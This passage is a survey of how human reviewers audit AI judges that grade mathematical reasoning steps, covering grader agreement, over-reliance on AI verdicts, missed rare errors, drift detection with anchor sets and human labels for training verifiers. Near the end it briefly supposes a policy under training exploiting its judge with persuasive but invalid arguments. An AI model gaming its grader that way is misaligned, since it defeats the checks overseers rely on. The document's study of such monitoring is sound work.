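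Experts agree less on research-level mathematics and when they use finer marking scales. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts graded AI answers to 43 research-level questions. Pairs of graders gave the same mark on a scale from 0 to 3 in 56.2% of comparisons, and came within one point in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Sometimes the second grader rejected a solution because they didn't know that a cited result existed. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts agreed on the exact mark for only 32.3% of 65 homework answers.

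Some disagreement is about grading conventions. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on 86.7% of grades for solution quality, but agreed with an AI grader on only 62.7% to 67.3%. The AI often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. A team that doesn't settle such conventions before an audit will count these disagreements as errors by the judge.

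People without special training make more mistakes, even on easy material. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to check solutions to school word problems and identify the faulty step, if there was one. Participants who read ordinary text were right 73.5% of the time. Those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram were right 85.6% of the time and took 58 seconds per solution instead of 65. A better layout may improve reviews without making them take longer, at least for short calculations.

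How well people detect errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. The workers detected 69.0% of the contradictions that the researchers had planted and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. They detected fewer errors when the explanation had a confident tone.

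Those three detection rates average 58%, close to the 60% in the example. The weakness on omissions is worrying for step grading, because a "Miracle Step" is a missing derivation. However, the workers had to say whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and some may not have counted a gap as one. Moral scenes also differ greatly from mathematics, where an expert reviewer can check whether each step follows from the previous ones.

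### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether people can improve on an AI rater that is usually better than they are. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users was factually accurate. The correct labels came from majority votes among three trained fact-checkers.

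The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was true and gave an overall verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

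The human raters came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, which screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first round, 475 people worked without AI help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. A majority vote of several people was right on 80.6% of sentences (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%).

Jain and colleagues then let the AI's verdict stand when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total:

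| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Escalation worked because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences they received. If they had decided every sentence, overall accuracy would have fallen. The gain from escalation may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. By these figures, about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were above the threshold, so more than half never reached a person even with a well-calibrated signal.

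In the next round, the researchers varied what people saw. They drew on the same pool of raters, spread those who had already taken part evenly across ten separate groups, and had an average of 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
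|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the others in its row.) The evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the explanation and verdicts made people follow the AI in both cases, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Showing the confidence score as well didn't prevent this, and neither did warning every assisted participant that the AI could be wrong. In a separate test, a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

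Another group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. These participants didn't over-rely on the AI, but the arguments didn't help them, and they were right 64.9% of the time. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, so many may have ignored it.

The 91.3% in the first table comes from a further round in which people saw only the evidence. Comparing it with the 89.3% for unaided people overstates the benefit of the evidence, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again and had gained practice. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when those sentences went to unaided raters and 90.5% when raters also saw the evidence. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered their individual accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.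 An AI verdict that doesn't help reviewers at first can therefore reduce their accuracy once they are more skilled.

The experiment was about facts that people can look up, while a mathematical step has to follow from earlier steps. In the nearest equivalent to showing only evidence, Dekoninck and colleagues began, after several hundred proofs, to show their experts lists of possible problems written by the model o4-mini, without a verdict. The experts said that the lists made them faster and more accurate, and how often they agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly. The comparison was before-and-after, not randomised, but it suggests that an AI can point to places worth checking without making experts more likely to agree with its verdict.

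### When the reviewer can see a wrong verdict

Other experiments show that people often follow wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's label and that label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and online workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Expertise therefore reduced over-reliance, but most of it remained.

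In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time under one interface and 35.4% under another, but they also overrode correct advice more often under the first (32.2% versus 22.6%). The design changed how often people deferred to the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. Across the experiment, overrides introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one.

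People who have worked with an AI can keep making its errors after it is taken away. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a task in which people classified images by the proportion of dark and light cells. On images where the AI gave bad advice, people using it were wrong 35% of the time, or 32% if they had been warned about AI errors, while people working alone were wrong 4% of the time. In a second phase, without the AI, people who had used it still made more errors on such images (24%, or 15% if warned) than those who never had (6%). A reviewer who has spent weeks reading a judge's verdicts may likewise repeat the judge's mistakes in a blind review.

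An AI verdict can still help when the AI is reliable and its claims are easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection files averaging about 55 pages. Half of the reviews came from students who saw an AI recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations from the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than unaided students. The published rates imply that they caught 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for the unaided students. They also raised fewer false alarms, although about half of the defects they reported still weren't real.

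The AI in that experiment was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. On Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences, the AI was less accurate than unaided people, which may explain why its verdicts didn't help there. But even when AI verdicts make people more accurate on average, they can bias an audit. A spot-check is meant to find the cases where the judge is wrong, and if the reviewer copies one of the judge's mistakes, that mistake is left out of the estimate of the judge's error rate.

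*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows how this distorts measurements. In an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks, AI suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the AI's. A model scored much better against those labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. A team that shows its reviewers the judge's verdicts could therefore see agreement rise even if the judge hasn't improved.

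Reviewers can avoid this by judging the case before they see the AI's verdict, but only if their first judgment is final. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people to assess defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the case where the supposed AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their judgment. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the 34.2% for people who chose whether to confirm or change the assessment without first judging the case.

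Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong assessment, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. A second experiment with 260 people had similar results. For spot-checks, a reviewer should submit a verdict before seeing the AI judge's, and the team should use the reviewer's verdict to estimate the error rate. If the reviewer later learns something from the judge's explanation, the team can record the correction separately.

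### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied how well people spot rare items mainly in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

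The effect also occurs in real jobs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks appear in well under 1% of cases.

One explanation is that people who rarely see a target need stronger evidence before they report one. This shift in their decision criterion leads to more misses but fewer false alarms. Another explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses.

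Attention also declines during a session, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that people who check AI labels start to agree with them passively as they tire.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to reading arguments. A visual search lasts seconds, and the searcher can give up before looking everywhere. Someone reviewing a proof has to follow its reasoning and may have to justify the verdict in writing, which makes it harder to approve a step without reading it. The criterion shift seems more likely to apply to proofs too. After approving 40 steps in a row, a reviewer who finds the next one slightly unclear may assume it is fine. An experiment could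 test this by varying the share of bad steps in otherwise similar proofs, but none seems to have been published.

The detection rates for reasoning come from material in which errors were common. Zhou and colleagues drew on a pool of 450 flawed solutions and 50 sound ones. Experts marked as incorrect 57% of the proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' collection and 42% of the steps in *Hard2Verify*. In the example with 60% detection, only 3% of the accepted steps are bad, and reviewers reject 1.8% of them. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reasoning, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors in such an audit than they did in the experiments.

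Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, which are long documents, and found serious defects in six. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements they studied. Court staff spend about four minutes on each file and have more than a dozen requirements to check. They may have missed the defects because serious ones are rare, but also because they had too little time.

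### Planted errors, second reviews and lighter loads

A team can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting known bad steps. Suppose it hides 50 among the 500 real steps and reviewers catch 30. The estimated detection rate is 60%, and dividing a reported error rate of 1.8% by it gives a corrected rate of 3.0%. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate could be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which puts the corrected error rate between 2.4% and 3.9%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 1.8%.

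The planted errors must also be as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the corrected rate will be 2.25% instead of the true 3%. Past mistakes that the judge accepted and a second expert later found are probably better to plant than invented errors. The team should also plant sound steps that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers reject good work.

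Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making bad steps less rare. In the example, they would raise the share of bad steps from 3% to about 12%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines planted trials as a remedy and describes the effect as hard to mitigate. For AI verdicts, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* proposes inserting wrong labels to test whether people are checking, and rewarding those who find them, but gives no experimental results for this proposal.

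Independent second reviews have more direct support. Dekoninck and colleagues' double grading exposed errors that one expert had overlooked. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters who saw the AI's evidence were right on 75.1% of low-confidence sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of bad steps, together they catch 84%. A third person can then settle the disagreements.

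The overlap between two reviewers can also be used to estimate how many bad steps both missed. Suppose each finds 9 bad steps on average, with 5.4 found by both. The estimated total is 9 × 9/5.4, or 15, which matches the 3% of 500 in the example. But this assumes that all bad steps are equally hard to find. If each reviewer catches 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half, each still finds 9 on average, but the overlap is larger and the estimate falls to 12, because both tend to miss the same steps, as two similar judges would.

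The second reviewer should also not know the first reviewer's verdict. Wolfe and colleagues also tried having two people search together, but this didn't reduce misses of rare targets. In proof checking, a reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a step may be tempted to skim it, just as they might if an AI had approved it.

The evidence for limiting workload is weaker. Mackworth's results and the role of mind wandering are reasons to keep sessions short, and the Los Angeles figures suggest that people with four minutes per file miss serious defects. However, the law students in Worledge and colleagues' experiment had a checklist and up to ten minutes per file, so their better detection can't be credited to time alone. Forcing people to respond more slowly was also one of the remedies that failed in visual search. No experiment described here tested how many proof steps a person can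 review in a day before accuracy falls. A team could find out by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in a session.

### How long 500 reviews take

The times in this table come from Zhou, Jain, Worledge and Pandit and colleagues, in that order:

| Material and reviewers | Time per review | Time for 500 |
|---|---|---|
| School word problem, general public | about 1 minute | 8 to 9 hours |
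| Factual sentence, online raters without AI help | 2.4 minutes | 20 hours |
| Less certain factual sentence, online raters, most with AI help | 4.2 minutes | 35 hours |
| Debt-collection file, trained law students | 14.1 minutes | 118 hours |
| One step of an olympiad-level solution, mathematical experts | about 16 minutes | about 130 hours |
| A whole olympiad-level solution, mathematical experts | 2.5 hours | 1,250 hours |

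AI help made the law students faster, but every form of it made Jain and colleagues' raters slower, perhaps because they had more to read.

Reaching a verdict on a whole proof can take much less time than the last row suggests. Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 experts finished grading in four weeks. Even at 40 hours a week each, they would have averaged at most about 22 minutes per grading. At that pace, 500 verdicts would take at most 190 hours, but they wouldn't include a separate verdict on every step.

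The 16 minutes per step covers an initial annotation and three rounds of review. If the four passes took equal time, each took about 4 minutes per step. A single pass over 500 steps would then take about 33 hours, a quarter of the time for all four, but nobody would check the reviewers' work. If two people independently read all 500 steps and 50 planted errors, they would do 1,100 readings, which would take about 73 hours a week. That is nearly full-time work for two people with advanced training in mathematics, not counting the time to settle their disagreements.

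## Monitoring experiments: detecting when judge and human standards move apart

Suppose an AI judge accepted 90% of the policy's steps in March and 85% in June. The policy may have got worse, the company that hosts the judge may have replaced the model, or the policy may have met harder problems. If the judge accepts 95% of algebra steps and 70% of steps in induction proofs, the overall acceptance rate will fall from 90% to 85% just because the share of induction steps rises from 20% to 40%.

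A fourth cause is a change in human standards. It appears in the spot-checks, where people begin to reject steps they would once have approved, or the reverse. It changes the judge's verdicts, and therefore its acceptance rate, only if the team then rewrites the judge's instructions or retrains it on the new labels.

Regrading old steps separates most of these causes:

| What changed | Current judge regrades old steps | People regrade old steps | Judge's acceptance rate within each kind of problem |
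|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Same verdicts | Same verdicts | Changes |
| The judge | Verdicts change | Same verdicts | Usually changes |
| The mix of cases | Same verdicts | Same verdicts | Stays the same |
| Human standards | Same verdicts | Verdicts change | Stays the same |

The last column is reliable only if the difficulty of the problems within each category stays the same. If the algebra problems became harder, the policy would appear to have gotten worse. A team that has kept an earlier version of the policy can avoid this confusion by having both versions solve the same problems.

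Two changes can also cancel out. If the policy improves by five points while a new judge is five points stricter, the acceptance rate stays at 90%. Regrading the March steps with the new judge would reveal that it is stricter, because it would accept only 85% of them.

### A bet on a fixed set of cases

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives the most complete method for telling whether the judge has changed or the material it grades has. It starts from a common way to monitor AI products, in which a cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a random sample, and an alarm goes off when the estimated quality falls. The alarm can go off because the product got worse or because a judge became stricter.

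Li therefore adds a human-labelled anchor set. After every five new outputs, the current judge regrades one randomly chosen anchor. New outputs never enter the set, so any change in these results must come from the judge rather than from a worse product or a different mix of cases.

The evidence builds up as a bet, much as in AAELI. Let $g_i$ be the judge's score minus the human label on the $i$-th regrading, and $g_0$ the average gap over the whole set at the start. Leaving out a rescaling step, each regrading multiplies a gambler's money by

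$$e_i = 1+\lambda_i\,(g_i-g_0).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. This gambler profits if the judge becomes more lenient, and a second gambler, whose formula has a minus sign, profits if the judge becomes stricter.

To apply this to step grading, take as anchors 200 steps that people rejected. Four weeks of the running example's spot-checks would supply them. The judge accepts 40% of these steps at the start, and an unannounced update raises this to 60%. With $\lambda=5/6$, the first gambler's money grows by half whenever the judge accepts an anchor and falls by a third whenever it rejects one:

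| Regrading | Judge's verdict | Multiplier | Money (starting from 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Accept | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | Reject | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Accept | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | Reject | 0.67 | 1.50 |

At the old rate, the average multiplier would be 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.67, or 1, so the game would be fair. At the new rate, if this pattern repeats, the money passes the alarm level of 20 on the 32nd regrading. As in AAELI, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level, so using two gamblers keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however often the team looks.

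Small changes take much longer to detect. If the update raised acceptance of bad steps from 40% to only 45%, even a bet of the best size would typically need nearly 600 regradings. Nobody knows the new rate in advance, so Li's method has to set the size of the bet from the gaps seen so far, which adds to the delay. But regrading takes no human time once people have labelled the anchors. At one anchor per five new steps, a judge that grades 100,000 steps a week would complete 600 regradings within a few hours.

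Li's rule for assigning blame compares the times of the two alarms. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of outputs after the product alarm (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge changed. If the window passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the product changed. This second verdict can mean a worse policy or a different mix of cases, and the team still has to work out which.

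### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on two datasets that people had already scored, HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) and the TL;DR summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, with any change coming after the first 300. One change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another kept the original model but gave it a stricter grading prompt.

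| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced judge detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Replaced judge detected with fewer, slower anchors | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms when nothing changed, Li's method | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False alarms when nothing changed, usual rolling test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling test compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after every regrading. It makes up to 240 comparisons per stream, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows. In the HelpSteer2 streams with a changed judge, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change. A classical detector with a threshold tuned on unchanged streams kept false alarms on HelpSteer2 to 8%, but it detected the replaced judge in only 8% of runs.

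Li's perfect score for the replaced judge on HelpSteer2 needs a small correction. The detection rate is 97% in the comparison with other detectors, which seems to count only alarms after the change, so two of the 60 alarms were probably false alarms from before it. The median delay was 498 outputs, or about 100 regradings.

The product alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have set it off. When a policy is in training, leniency is the more dangerous change, because a lenient judge gives bad steps more reward and the rising scores look like progress. The anchor test can detect increased leniency because it bets in both directions.

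The stricter prompt was a harder test of the blame rule because it lowered the scores that the product alarm uses. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the method gave the correct verdict in 110 of the 120 runs and wrongly blamed the product in the other 10. With a window of 50, it wrongly blamed the product in 29. In half of the 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li still counts "the judge changed" as correct in those runs, because the changed judge's scores can't support any conclusion about the product. A team that stopped at this verdict would miss the product's decline.

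The anchors also have to produce evidence faster than the product alarm. In a test on HelpSteer2 with a large artificial shift in the judge's scores and no other change, the method never wrongly attributed the shift to the product when it used 200 anchors and one regrading per five outputs. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 outputs, it did so in 48 of 60 runs. Li changed the number of anchors and the regrading rate together, but the speed probably depends mainly on the rate, since each regrading draws from the whole set.

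These figures all come from scores for whole answers and summaries, and nobody seems to have run the test on reasoning steps. A step judge's yes-or-no verdicts also give less detail than Li's scores on several qualities.

### Changes that an average conceals

Li's test measures the average gap between judge and human labels, so it can miss a change in which mistakes the judge rewards. For example, if a new judge accepts 30 bad anchors that the old one rejected and rejects 30 that the old one accepted, the average stays the same and neither gambler profits.

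Zhang and Yang (2026) found something close to this in one of the three model updates they examined in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had the old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals using the same instructions. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and the confidence interval included zero. But it was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third.

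The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was closer to a uniform shift, making the judge more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the third pair, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each one, so a person who read only its explanations might not have noticed the identical scores. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not occur on code reviews.

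Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

- If the judge has stopped distinguishing good cases from bad ones, do not use it.
- If it ranks cases in a different order, grade the important cases again or keep the old judge.
- If only the general level has moved, adjust the scores.

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on steps, the first kind of failure is that it accepts nearly everything, and the second is that it accepts about as many steps as before, but different ones. The team can detect both by comparing the verdicts on each anchor, but it needs to know how often the same judge changes its verdict when it grades a step twice. After the Mistral update, for example, 59% of the top-ranked proposals changed places with others, only 14 percentage points more than when one version scored the proposals twice.

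Adjusting the scores has limited use. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in changes to individual scores. Giving both versions the same background facts also hardly reduced the gap between them.

Anchors were also a poor guide to the size of a change. Zhang and Yang had built half of their 48 anchors to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. On these anchors Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter, nearly three times the shift on ordinary proposals. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors but by 0.73 on ordinary proposals. An anchor set can show that a judge has changed, but to measure how much the change affects its current steps, a team needs to have both versions grade a random sample of those steps.

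It can do this only if the old version still exists. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues for a pinned local judge, which the team runs itself and doesn't update, because hosted models are unstable. That removes one of the four causes but leaves the team with an older judge.

### Whether a newer judge is a better one

A change that shows up on the anchors may be an improvement, so the team also needs to know which version of the judge agrees better with people. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared upgrading a judge by moving to larger Qwen3 models with upgrading it through four successive releases from MiniMax. Three of their four datasets contain pairs of answers with human preferences, and the fourth contains single answers that people had graded.

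Only two of 18 upgrades from one version to the next on the paired data gave gains that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both came from replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 4-billion one. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, this raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons, even the 32-billion model scored 77%, below the smallest model's 78%.

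No step between MiniMax releases gave a significant gain, but that doesn't show the releases were equally good. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is based only on cases where one version was right and the other wrong. Suppose a new judge corrects 14 of the old one's mistakes on 200 anchors and makes 6 new ones. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the four-point rise in accuracy could still be luck. The largest difference between neighbouring MiniMax releases was 2.2 points, which would be only about nine of LLMBar's 419 comparisons.

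Better judges were also less biased, though not free of bias. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. No judge was best on every dataset.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested stronger models on a task that is hard even for specialists. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then kept 92 pairs where the scores differed clearly. They estimate that other researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

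With 92 pairs, a score has to be above about 60% or below about 40% to differ reliably from guessing. We can't use the results to rank the models or to conclude that newer ones have become worse, but they suggest that a model that does well on general tests isn't automatically a good judge of this material. The human standard also has limits. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

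Errors in reasoning steps are usually easier to establish than the merits of a research plan, so general progress in models may carry over better to grading steps than to grading plans. Before switching judges, a team can test whether the new one grades steps better by having both grade the same recent human-labelled steps.

### When people change their standards

The standards behind human labels can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, gave an early account of this, based on a study of nine practitioners who used a tool for evaluating language-model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add and reinterpret criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Because of it, labels from the start and end of a single session may follow different rules.

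Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for changes over a longer period by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas per wave, plus one human-written idea that stayed the same across both waves. Between the waves, the team adjusted its AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas.

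On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but ratings of the repeated idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After subtracting each researcher's change on the repeated idea, Zhang and colleagues found no gain for the AI ideas, which were now 0.16 points lower. Without the repeated idea, the team might have credited the 0.29-point rise to its adjusted evaluator.

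This is weaker evidence of drift than the paper's title suggests. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The corrected result for the AI ideas is just as uncertain, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 remains possible. The two waves also shared, on average, nearly three of their six AI ideas. When the researchers excluded these, a raw gain of 0.57 shrank to a non-significant 0.12.

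The study gives stronger evidence that individual ratings are noisy. A researcher's score for the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with 95% confidence that their opinion had changed. Averaging over many people removes this noise but not a shift in standards. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how heavily the researchers weighted qualities such as originality and clarity.

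Standards for judging mathematical steps can change, even though these verdicts leave less room for opinion than ratings of research ideas. Reviewers may decide that a solution can cite a well-known theorem without proving it, or learn to recognise a fallacy they used to miss. Fatigue can also make them more likely to approve steps, even when their standards have not changed.

### Relabelling old cases alongside new ones

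A team can measure changes in human standards as Zhang and colleagues did, but with many repeated cases. Suppose people rejected 10% of a random sample of steps in March and 14% in June. In June the reviewers also receive 400 steps from the March sample, mixed in with the new ones and without the old verdicts. They rejected 40 of these in March and reject 52 in June, because 20 verdicts change from approval to rejection and 8 change the other way.

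The standard applied to identical material has therefore become 3 percentage points stricter, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. That accounts for most of the 4-point rise in rejections. The remaining point could come from the policy or the mix of cases, but it is far too small to measure with 500 checks a month. Without the old steps for comparison, the team would have concluded that the policy had got worse.

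The steps to be relabelled need to be a random sample of the old ones. If the team relabelled only steps that people had once rejected, every careless reversal would turn a rejection into an approval, and ordinary inconsistency would look like growing leniency. To see whether individual reviewers have changed, the same reviewers should grade the steps again. If new staff grade them, the result combines changes in opinion with differences between people, but it still shows whether the March and June labels are comparable.

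Repeating 400 reviews at 16 minutes a step takes about 107 hours. Repeating only 100 would cut that to 27 hours, but the margin of error would be about 5 points. A quarterly check is more realistic than a weekly one for material this hard.

Relabelling shows that the standard has changed, but to judge whether it should have, reviewers have to discuss the steps on which their verdicts changed. In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion revealed that some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgments together raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. In the example, a team could correct any misreadings behind the 28 changed verdicts, then decide whether any remaining changes reflect a better standard.

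If the human standard changes and the team retrains the judge to follow it, the judge will depart from the old anchor labels and set off the anchor alarm, even though it is doing what people now want. The team then has to relabel the anchors and calculate a new baseline. Li recommends such refreshes but leaves open how often to do them.

Anchors also can't show how the judge handles new kinds of reasoning. If the policy finds a persuasive but invalid argument that appears nowhere in the anchor set, the judge can accept it every time while its verdicts on the anchors stay the same. Li's product alarm wouldn't help, because it measures quality by the strong judge's scores, which would stay high or rise. Human spot-checks of the policy's latest steps can catch this, and some live products already use weekly human samples for a similar purpose.

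The same spot-checks can keep the anchor set up to date. Every reviewed step already has a human label, so adding some of them each month requires no extra labelling. The current judge has to grade the new anchors first, because changing the set changes the average gap between judge and human grades, so a new baseline is needed. Keeping some of the oldest anchors also makes sense, because a slow shift over a year can't be detected with a set that is completely replaced every few months.

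Anchors can also become stale if newer judges have seen them in training. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the research proposals and Qwen 3.5 only 12%. The two versions' scores differed somewhat more on recognised proposals, but these were also older and better, so familiarity may not be the reason. Keeping anchors private and out of any data used to train or adjust the judge rules out familiarity as a cause.

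Each refresh that restarts the bet also restarts the false-alarm limit. If each run has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm and the team restarts four times a year, it should expect up to 0.4 false alarms a year, or at most one every two and a half years on average.

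## Reports from training runs: human labels in step and proof verifiers

Spot-checks and anchor sets use human labels to measure an existing judge. Teams that build their own verifiers also need human labels, often tens of thousands, to train them.

### Convincing wrong answers

The best-known early collection is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for competition mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (a neutral step might be a poor suggestion that was still valid) and, in the main phase, stopped at the first negative one. To qualify for that phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers included more test questions in the later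 work and removed labellers whose accuracy fell too low.

People learn little from marking obvious errors, so the researchers mostly chose "convincing wrong-answer" solutions to label. These had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, so the verifier must have accepted at least one bad step. The researchers retrained the verifier and chose new solutions ten times. Their rule requires an answer key and misses unsound solutions with a right answer, such as the digit-cancelling one.

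Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing convincing solutions to label takes 2.6 times fewer labels than choosing at random. They couldn't afford to test this with people, so their large verifier supplied the labels for smaller ones. They used their verifiers to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, and didn't train a policy on the grades.

### Labelling the cases on which a verifier is inconsistent

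Proof problems have no final answer to check, so a team needs another way to find the verifier's likely mistakes. The Outcome-based Process Verifier from Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, uses its own inconsistency:

1. Another model condenses a long chain of reasoning into a solution of about seven steps.
2. The verifier checks this solution several times. Each time, it names the first wrong step or reports that there is none.
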